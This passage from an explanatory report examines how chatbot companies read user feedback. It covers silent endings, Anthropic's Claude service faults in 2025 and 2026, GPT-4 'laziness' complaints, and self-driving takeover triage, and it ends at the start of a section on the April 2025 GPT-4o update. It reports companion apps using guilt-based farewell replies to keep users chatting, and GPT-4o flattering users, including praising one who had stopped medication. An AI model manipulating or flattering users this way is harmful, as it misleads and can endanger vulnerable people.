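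A silent ending can be evidence that an answer was sound. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are failures. Users leave silently after 80% of the sound answers but only 60% of the failures, because the other failures prompt a complaint or another try. Of the 780 silent endings, 60 follow a failure, a rate of 7.7%, compared with 10% for all answers. A company that sent every abandoned conversation for investigation, as one of the rules in Amazon's TRACE system does, would then find a smaller share of failures than if it picked conversations at random.

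Kireyev's comparisons of WildChat and LMSYS conversations suggest that refusals make some users leave. Silent endings after one kind of answer can therefore be a useful warning if they are unusually frequent compared with the normal rate for similar requests.

### Two identical endings

Suppose a student and a receptionist both ask a chatbot how to delete a blank page at the end of a Word document. It gives them the same three steps, and neither writes again. The steps work for the student but not for the receptionist, because a table in her document is holding the page in place, so she asks a colleague. The two logs are identical, so no analysis of the text could show whose problem was solved.

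Evidence from after the conversation could help, but none of it is conclusive:

| What happens later | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the same question the next day | The answer failed | The user forgot the steps |
| The user returns with a different question | The answer worked | The user blamed Word for the problem |
| The user copies the answer | The answer looked useful | The user copied it to show a colleague what went wrong |
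| The finished document has no blank page | The answer worked | A colleague fixed it |
| The user never returns | Little by itself | The user had no more questions, or lost trust |

A repeated question is probably the most practical of these signs, since a company can detect it from its own logs. To do so, the company has to recognize the same question in different wording and link a person's visits. Linking visits is easier in a product with accounts than in WildChat, where users were anonymous. The state of the finished document is stronger evidence, but the company sees it only if the chatbot works inside the software used to write it. Collecting any of this evidence also means monitoring people more closely.

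A company could instead ask a random sample of users whether the answer had solved their problem. It would learn more by asking a day later, when the student and the receptionist have both tried the steps. But someone would still have to check the answers for errors that users never discover, because neither this survey nor most of the evidence in the table would reveal them.

### Apps that discourage people from leaving

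A company that treats leaving as a failure has a reason to make its chatbot harder to leave. De Freitas and colleagues examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They describe the 1,200 farewells as real, but GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a randomly chosen farewell.

The app replied to 37% of the farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot had taken that day. The conversations were short and a model wrote the farewells, so the figure may not match what regular users experience.

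The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, on measures such as time spent and messages sent. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

An angry reply such as "I told you, I have to go" looks like continued engagement in a log. Under a label based on conversation length, like the one Chai Research tested in 2023, the manipulative message before it would count as a good answer because the user kept writing. Chai's app was one of the six in the audit, but the audit does not show that training on such labels caused the app's replies. A company that uses conversation length could avoid rewarding these tactics by measuring only up to the user's first goodbye.

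## User complaints during faults in Claude's service

In August 2025, users of Claude correctly complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took about a month to find the causes because the complaints at first looked like those it receives all the time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

### Three bugs in August 2025

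A chatbot's answers depend on the computers that run the model as well as on the model itself. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it both directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. All three bugs were in the systems that run Claude.

The *routing error* began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers being prepared for a version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Those requests got worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

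About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, each independently, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

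The *output corruption* began on 25 August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Someone writing in English might see a Thai word in the middle of a reply, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

The *token selection bug* was harder to diagnose. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing at random among the likely ones. The TPU servers used a fast approximate method to find the likely ones, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until late August, when engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

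| Bug | Claude models | When | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August until a fix that began on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | None |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3) | None |

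Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms were affected much less. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two bugs did not affect those platforms. Two programmers could therefore give conflicting but accurate accounts of whether Claude had got worse.

### Why the diagnosis took a month

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. They began to roll out a fix for the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after the error started.

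Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August. The dates match those of the output corruption. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character broke a program and Claude noticed and fixed the error, a test that only runs the finished program would record a success, even though a user would have seen the error.

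Privacy rules also slowed the work, because Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down in the app therefore makes the conversation easier for engineers to examine, while a complaint on Reddit usually does not give them one to look at. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed community reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

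Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check its claim that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. The description of the bugs is more credible because it is specific and includes code that reproduced one of them.

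### How a fault disappears in the total

Anthropic has not published its complaint rates, but hypothetical ones can show why the early reports were easy to miss. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of normal answers and 3% of answers affected by a bug. If the bug affects 0.8% of answers, the overall rate rises by 0.02 percentage points (0.8% of the 2.5-point difference), to 0.52%. If it affects 16%, the rate rises by 0.4 points, to 0.9%.

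The count of thumbs-down also varies by chance. For a rate *p* and *n* answers, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.022 points for 100,000 answers and 0.007 points for one million. The table gives the same comparison in thumbs-down:

| | In 100,000 answers | In one million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal number of thumbs-down | 500 | 5,000 |
| Typical variation by chance | ±22 | ±71 |
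| Extra if the bug affects 0.8% of answers | 20 | 200 |
| Extra if the bug affects 16% of answers | 400 | 4,000 |

At 100,000 answers, the smaller bug adds about as many thumbs-down as random variation does on an ordinary day. At one million, the increase is almost three standard errors, so a large company might expect to detect it.

But the normal rate is not constant. Users send different requests at weekends, schools reopen, and a competitor's new model makes people less patient. Suppose these influences typically move the true rate by 0.05 points from one day to the next. The smaller bug's effect of 0.02 points is then well within the usual range, and collecting more answers doesn't help, because the drift affects all of them. The larger bug would still be obvious within a day.

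Collecting feedback over more days helps more than collecting more of it each day. If each day's drift were independent of the last, the average over 25 days would typically be off by only 0.01 points, and the smaller bug would begin to stand out. The similarity to the 24 days between the start of the routing error and the jump in complaints is a coincidence, since the figures in this example are invented. Real drift often lasts for weeks, as it does when a new school term starts, so detecting the bug could take much longer.

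### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
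| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

Anthropic had chosen the lower default because some users complained that Claude reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse answers with much less delay on most tasks. Users then complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find. Most users kept the default, which an analyst might have taken for satisfaction, but the complaints continued and Anthropic reversed the change.

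The deletion of old reasoning was an ordinary bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear its earlier reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it cleared its reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

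Anthropic believes the same bug made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to reprocess text that it could otherwise have reused. A company that sorted complaints by subject could easily have sent those about Claude's forgetfulness and those about usage limits to different teams.

In both years, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce them. The delays were similar, at 30 days for the routing error and 34 for the lower default. But the causes differed, which affected the remedies. Tests that compare working and broken servers are unlikely to detect a problem caused by a setting that the company chose on purpose. In 2026, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every change to the tool's standing instructions more widely and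 release risky changes gradually.

Many public complaints gave engineers little information for diagnosing a fault. One user quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* called the tool superficial and stupid, and another could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or mixing tasks in a long conversation had confused it. Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, however, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, replied that recent changes were mainly product choices and that showing users less of Claude's thinking did not affect how it worked.

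Anthropic's later account partly supports Laurenzo, since two of the three changes reduced the reasoning available to Claude. But none of the three began before 4 March, so they can't explain a decline from January. There may have been another cause, or her analysis may have reflected the change in how much thinking was visible.

Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic published its explanation, some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit". If the unhappiest customers cancel, the complaint rate can fall even though the fault remains.

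### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Willison found the 2025 notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Late in 2023, for example, many ChatGPT users decided that GPT-4 had become lazy. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) describes users who asked for code and received a fragment, with instructions to fill in the rest themselves.

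OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any laziness was unintentional. *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, in The Decoder, reports further posts in which OpenAI said that a model might get worse on only some prompts, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. That could explain why complaints grew weeks after an update. Users might also have been attempting harder tasks or losing patience. Or the servers might have had a fault, which OpenAI's statement did not rule out. Anthropic's bugs in 2025 made answers worse without any update to the model.

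One popular theory held that GPT-4 had learned from human writing to slow down in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* calls the theory unproven, but reports that a developer found answers were 5% shorter when the model was told it was December rather than May.

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in January that was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", without identifying a cause. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new version seemed lazier overall on the coding tool's own laziness test, though it did better than its predecessor in one of two formats for editing code. Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive wrote on 4 February that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". The release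 suggests that OpenAI took the complaints seriously, but it does not establish that GPT-4 had declined.

OpenAI investigated a later wave of complaints much more thoroughly. In autumn 2025, users reported that its coding tool, Codex, was getting worse, although the company's main product measures showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team assigned a group of engineers to test possible explanations for a week. They found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarising a long conversation reduced accuracy. They also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

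Even a careful search can miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch) is a developer's account of tracing another Codex fault, in January 2026, to a release of 1 October 2025. That release came a month before OpenAI published its findings. The fault can't have caused the earliest complaints, which began around mid-September, and it is unknown how many of the later ones it explains.

### Single complaints and complaint rates

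A single complaint can establish a fault if it includes the evidence. An English answer with a Thai word in the middle shows that something is broken, because a working model almost never produces one, but it does not show how many other answers have the same problem. "Claude feels stupid today" shows very little, because somebody writes it every day. A thumbs-down without a comment is also weak evidence about the answer it marks, as the earlier precision figures suggest.

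A rise in the complaint rate can show that something has changed, even when nobody can verify the individual complaints, but it does not show what. The answers may be worse, or a popular post about Claude's decline may have prompted people to press a button they normally ignore. Reading a sample of the complaints helps to tell which, but less so when the fault affects few answers. In the invented example, 53% of thumbs-down come from affected answers when the bug is at its worst, but under 5% do when it affects 0.8% of answers. In the second case, an engineer who read 100 thumbs-down answers at random would probably find about five from the wrong servers, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

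Breaking the rate down by server would make the same small fault obvious. Of one million answers, 8,000 would come from the wrong servers. Those answers would normally receive about 40 thumbs-down, give or take six, but would receive 240 with the bug. With only 100,000 answers, the wrong servers would receive 24 thumbs-down instead of four. Comparing servers on the same day also removes much of the drift, because a school holiday or a popular post should affect them all about equally, provided they handle similar requests.

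A breakdown helps only if it separates the answers affected by the fault from the rest. If the company divided its million answers among ten equally common topics, each topic would have 20 extra thumbs-down against a chance variation of 22, so the bug would be harder to see than in the total. Dividing the answers in every possible way creates false alarms. On any given day, about 23 of 1,000 combinations of model, platform and task would by chance exceed their normal rate by at least two standard errors.

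OpenAI made such comparisons easier for Codex by linking each report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and its engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. But a company can only compare groups it has thought of. Few people would have separated Claude Code sessions with an hour's break from those without one until a user complained that Claude had lost track of the conversation after lunch. Anthropic could then compare complaint rates for the two kinds of session to find out whether that user was unlucky or had found a bug.

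## How driver takeovers are sorted, and what chatbot logs lack

Companies that test self-driving cars also have to interpret human reactions, in the form of takeovers. In a takeover, which the industry also calls a disengagement, a human driver takes control from an automated driving system. A takeover can be as ambiguous as a thumbs-down, but the car records far more about it than a chatbot records about a click.

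### Who takes over and what the car records

Some takeovers come from trained test drivers in cars that companies are developing to drive themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles expects these drivers to watch the road and the system, and to be able to take control at any time. Other takeovers come from customers using driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Test drivers take over as part of their job, while customers may also do so to overtake a lorry.

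*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers of production cars. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the takeover to ten seconds after it and includes video of the road ahead, the car's speed, the driver's steering and pedal use, any alerts, and the distance to the car in front if the radar detected one. Drivers braked first in 40% of the takeovers, steered first in 25% and accelerated first in 14%. In another 14%, the system switched off without any detected action by the driver. Ten drivers supplied 40% of the recordings, and some of the others volunteered through online enthusiast forums, so these shares may not hold for ordinary drivers.

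### One takeover in four steps

Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has explained how it investigates takeovers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. It lists every collision, however slight, and every collision that Waymo's simulations predicted would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Its account of one takeover, Event A, is detailed enough to follow through four steps of triage: reconstructing the scene, assigning a cause, simulating what would have happened without the takeover, and grading the severity.

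Late one night, a Waymo car was travelling straight in its lane when another car came towards it, going the wrong way. The test driver took over. Waymo had recorded its own car's position, speed and acceleration up to the takeover, and the other car's path before and after it.

The cause seems clear, because the other driver was in the wrong lane. The California DMV's form for the state's 2026 rules, the *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, lists nine causes, including software, hardware, weather and construction. Event A would come under "actions of other road users". The form allows several causes, so if Waymo's software had been slow to detect the oncoming car, an analyst could have added a software issue.

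For the simulation, Waymo ran the recorded data through the same version of the software that had been driving the car. The simulated Waymo car detected the oncoming car, braked fully and stopped in its lane. It is harder to know what the other driver would have done. Waymo normally predicts this with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision, calibrated on real collisions and near misses. In Event A, it instead assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have continued along the recorded path. In the simulation, the other car then hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph.

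Waymo grades severity from S0, where it expects no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. It graded Event A as S1, which means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and expected an airbag to inflate.

The driver had good reason to take over, but the software had done nothing obviously wrong. An analyst who counted every necessary takeover as a software failure would therefore mislabel Event A. The grade also depends on the assumption that the other driver would not have woken up and swerved. Schwall and colleagues accept that such simulations are not definitive, but Waymo can check parts of them. For example, it tests on closed courses whether a real car brakes as the simulated one does, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

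When a simulation reveals a weakness, engineers use the simulation to develop and test a fix. Waymo also adds the takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later software.

### How many takeovers follow danger

Very few of Waymo's takeovers prevented a collision. Its simulations predicted contact after 27 of them and no contact after more than 99.9%, which implies over 27,000 takeovers in all. None of the actual or simulated collisions reached S2. These are Waymo's own results, and outsiders can't check the proprietary models behind them.

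Wang and colleagues used a wider definition, counting a takeover as critical if the car was less than three seconds from hitting the vehicle in front at current speeds, or was following it by less than 0.8 seconds. Only 285 takeovers (1.8%) met this definition. When the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, the median time to a collision was 14.9 seconds. The definition leaves out dangers from the side, such as drifting towards a barrier, so the true share of critical takeovers is probably higher.

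In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used the widest definition, identifying "tricky situations" in 8,729 of 18,928 Autopilot takeovers, or about 46%. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 tricky situations. It reports that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and reacted to it quickly in 4.5%, which is about 2% of all the takeovers.

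| Takeovers | What counted as danger | Share of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's test drivers | Simulation predicts a collision | Under 0.1% |
| Drivers studied by Wang and colleagues | Vehicle ahead is dangerously close | 1.8% |
| Tesla drivers studied at MIT | Any tricky situation, including those the driver anticipated | 46% |

The studies involve different cars and drivers, but much of the spread in their results comes from how they define danger. A takeover therefore has no fixed precision as a sign of danger. The precision of a thumbs-down as a sign of model failure also depends on how failure is defined, but car companies can at least define danger in seconds and miles per hour.

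### California's reports and their critics

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their takeovers. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Human drivers started 86% of the takeovers, often out of caution, because companies told test drivers to take over if they had any doubt. A company could therefore change its number of takeovers by changing that instruction, even if its software stayed the same.

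Khan and colleagues sorted the reports by the part of the driving task that had gone wrong:

| Cause | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Misjudging where another car will go | 24% |
| Planning | Failing to give way | 21% |
| System | Hardware or software issue | 17% |
| Perception | Failing to detect an object correctly | 17% |
| Control | Braking or steering badly | 11% |
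| Localisation | An error in the map | 9% |
| Outside the system | Another driver's illegal manoeuvre | 1% |

These shares are less exact than they look. Companies described each takeover in their own words and often reused the same phrases, so only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so its wording had a large effect on the totals. Bosch, which began reporting in 2023, wrote nearly half of that year's distinct descriptions and mostly cited control. Control rose from 11% to 28% of distinct descriptions in a year, which could have happened without any change in the other companies' cars.

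The 1% attributed to outside causes is also suspiciously low, because Schwall and colleagues found that another road user had made an error in nearly all of Waymo's actual and simulated collisions. When a car cuts in, one company may blame that car's driver, while another may blame its own software for failing to predict the move.

Companies also disagreed about which takeovers to report. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a takeover that followed a detected failure or was needed for safety. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo used simulation to leave out takeovers if nothing bad would have happened without them. Other companies reported far more. One study that Khan and colleagues review counted 159,840 takeovers and 124 crashes between 2014 and 2018, or one crash for every 1,289 takeovers. Two companies supplied about 147,000 of those takeovers. *Areas of Improvement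 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites another study that found one crash for every 178 takeovers. Because this ratio can differ sevenfold between studies of the same state's reports, it is a poor measure of how dangerous takeovers are.

Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already objected that different teams reported different things. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Waymo as saying that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system. It also quotes the founder of Cruise, another robotaxi company, who called it a myth that takeovers showed whether a car was ready. Companies have an interest in playing down such figures, but Cruise was criticising a measure that made it look better, as its miles per takeover had just risen by 134%.

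California's DMV said at the time that the reports were not for comparing companies, but people kept using them to judge companies anyway. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro drove 646 miles per takeover in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. Nuro had 244 takeovers in 2025 and 103 in 2024, so the drop is too large to be chance. Worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers could explain it.

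California's DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency dropped the old reports because they did not provide "meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering even routine and precautionary takeovers. That is broader than the definition in the regulations, so the DMV's documents were inconsistent about what companies had to count.

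A company must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from driving reliably. This excludes takeovers for comfort, but it may also exclude some of the most useful ones. In another study that Khan and colleagues review, 69% of the takeovers reported in 2021 came from limits in the system's abilities, such as failing to detect an object, and only 14% came from a clear fault. If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, they will stop reporting many of the 69%. The new rules partly make up for this by also requiring companies to report hard braking and immobilised cars, which can happen without a takeover, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

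### Reasons for a takeover and reasons for a thumbs-down

The recordings show what the driver did but not why. Wang and colleagues inferred the reason mainly from what happened around the takeover. They usually classed a takeover as planned if the driver then turned, changed lanes or stopped at a traffic light, and as forced otherwise. Four experts reviewed 500 recordings and agreed with 84% of the classifications overall and 77% of the "forced" ones. However, a driver may change lanes because the car has just frightened her. The experts also decided by looking for a deliberate manoeuvre, so their agreement does little to show that a manoeuvre is a reliable sign of why the driver took over.

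Context can help explain why a driver took over. Bryan Reimer of MIT and his co-authors found that when drivers using Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise braked at normal motorway speed, an exit was often coming up. Those drivers were probably choosing a route rather than avoiding danger.

Five common reasons for a takeover each have a rough counterpart among thumbs-down:

| Reason | Takeover | Thumbs-down | Where the match fails |
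|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | The car is heading for a stopped lorry | The answer recommends a harmful dose of medicine | The driver can see the lorry, but the user may not know that the dose is harmful |
| Caution | The driver brakes in case the car has missed a cyclist | The user doubts a correct answer | Braking may prevent a collision, while a thumbs-down prevents nothing |
| Comfort | The car follows a lorry too slowly | The answer is too long | The user may have asked for a short answer, which makes its length a failure |
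| Route choice | The driver takes the next exit | The user decides that the recipe should be vegan | A user can simply type the new wish and never press the button |
| Error | The driver's knee knocks the controls | The user presses the wrong thumb, or wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia | The car's movements may show that nothing was wrong, but a click looks the same in each case |

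A user who complains about a correct refusal is most like a driver who presses the accelerator because the car is keeping to the speed limit. Such complaints counted heavily against models in Chatbot Arena. An analyst can compare the car's speed with the limit, but deciding whether a chatbot was right to refuse usually means judging what the user intended to do.

### One thumbs-down in the same four steps

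Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a white jumper. It tells her to soak the jumper in diluted bleach, and she gives the answer a thumbs-down without a comment. Bleach is reasonable for white cotton but destroys wool.

The log contains her question, the answer, the time and the model version, but not the scene around her. The analyst can't see the label in the jumper or tell whether she has already used the bleach. Most of what matters to a chatbot's answer is outside the chat, whereas a car's cameras and radar record most of what matters to its next few seconds. She could have sent a photograph of the label, but she had no reason to think of it.

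*The cause.* If the jumper is wool, the chatbot failed by not asking about the fabric, but if it is cotton, she may have disliked the smell of bleach or found the answer too long. An analyst could reasonably say that the chatbot should have mentioned wool in either case, but could have made that judgement from the answer alone, without the thumbs-down.

*The simulation.* Half of this step is easier for a chatbot than for a car, because the company can send the same question to the same model 1,000 times and count how many answers recommend bleach without a warning. But the company also has to predict what the woman would have done if she hadn't spotted a problem. She might have checked the label, asked her mother or followed the advice immediately. Waymo has to predict only a few seconds of braking or swerving, and it can calibrate its predictions against records of real collisions. A chatbot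 company could have another language model play the user, but it could not tell whether the imitation was realistic without records of what people do after reading such answers.

Waymo can grade the severity of a collision by estimating the chance of injury from its speed and angle. The harm from the chatbot's answer ranges from nothing to a ruined jumper, depending on the fabric and on what she did. Some answers are easier to grade. Mixing bleach with vinegar gives off poisonous chlorine gas, so if the chatbot had told her to do that, the answer would deserve a high severity grade whatever the fabric.

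Even where the triage of thumbs-downs works, it starts from a less complete list of events than the triage of driver takeovers, because users have no duty to press the button. In an invented example, a test car makes a mistake at 1% of junctions. An attentive driver takes over after 95% of the mistakes and, out of caution, at 2% of the other junctions. Only 32% of takeovers then follow a mistake, but where the driver does not take over, the chance of a mistake is 0.05%, a twentieth of the usual rate. The duty to intervene leads to many unnecessary takeovers, but it also makes the absence of a takeover good evidence that the car made no mistake. In the earlier chatbot example, the absence of a thumbs-down lowered the chance of a failure only from 10% to 9.8%.

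### What a chatbot company can copy

Cause codes are the easiest part to copy. California's experience suggests that the company should fix the list in advance, because free descriptions depend too much on who writes them. A reviewer could choose from codes such as false statement, missed instruction, unnecessary refusal, correct refusal, style, change of mind and unclear. If reviewers can select several codes, they don't have to choose between them when an answer is both wrong and too long.

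Such codes identify what was wrong with the answer but not why. Khan and colleagues say the same of their own categories, which mostly describe what the system did badly and rarely give the root cause. A reviewer who saw a Thai word in an English answer from Claude in August 2025 could have recorded the word, but would have needed server records to trace it to a wrong setting.

Severity grades can also be used for chatbot feedback if they measure the harm that could come to a person who follows the answer, rather than the user's anger. Reviewers would have no crash statistics to base their grades on, so two of them may grade the same complaint differently. A company would therefore need written examples for each grade and regular checks that reviewers agree. Even rough grades would keep 50 complaints about bullet points from ranking above one about a dangerous dose.

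A chatbot company can also look for failures where no user has reacted, as California now does by collecting reports of hard braking. It could review certain kinds of conversations, such as those in which code the chatbot wrote failed to run or someone asked about medicines. Reviewing a random sample of unmarked answers as well would cover failures that such rules don't anticipate.

Random samples are good at finding common failures but often miss rare ones. If a share *p* of answers are failures, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%. A reviewer who reads 300 answers and finds no failure can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a failure. Larger samples make sense for subjects where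 a failure could hurt someone.

A chatbot company can also build a counterpart to Waymo's library of scenarios. Once reviewers have confirmed that an answer failed, the company can test every later version of the model on the same request many times.

### Drivers who do not take over

A driver who trusts the system too much may not notice that a takeover is necessary. Scientific American describes a 1948 experiment in which radar operators watched a clock for irregular movements, and their accuracy dropped sharply after 30 minutes. Reliable automation gives people even less to watch for. InsideEVs' *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study* reports research in which drivers looked away from the road or did something else more often when they used systems like Autopilot than when they didn't.

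Fridman and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, judging that drivers had responded in time in every tricky situation the study examined. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* objects that the researchers had screened and trained some of the drivers and had recruited others partly through online forums, including ones popular with Tesla fans. The data also contained no crashes.

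A more basic problem with using takeovers to measure attention is that the researchers searched for tricky situations only among takeovers. A driver who looked at his phone while the car drifted towards a barrier and corrected itself would not appear in the sample. A perfect record of timely responses is much weaker evidence of attention if the sample leaves out drivers who did not respond. Wang and colleagues' recordings have the same gap.

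The Drive quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. If he is right, the number of takeovers could fall as drivers gain experience, even if the car drives no better. A company that took the fall as a sign of progress could be mistaking drivers' inattention for an improvement in the car.

Some missed takeovers are discovered because they end in a crash. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) mention recent fatal collisions involving Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, and such crashes leave wreckage that investigators can examine. Misplaced trust in a chatbot rarely leaves such evidence, which is one reason most of the failures researchers identified in WildChat drew no visible reaction.

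## Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Someone who trusts a flattering chatbot may give it a thumbs-up. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and released it mainly because users approved of it.

### From launch to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. Over the weekend, people posted examples of its answers online. Fortune described one in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts a more worrying case, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for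 speaking their truth.

Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning all users to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May 2025 and describes the training and the decision to launch.

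In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts and is trained to raise the scores they receive, which are called reward signals. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations.

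OpenAI had already used ratings of false answers to improve GPT-4, and in its first explanation of the update it described thumbs ratings as one of the usual ways it teaches models to behave. It did not make clear in either explanation how the new signal differed from these earlier uses.

### The decision to launch

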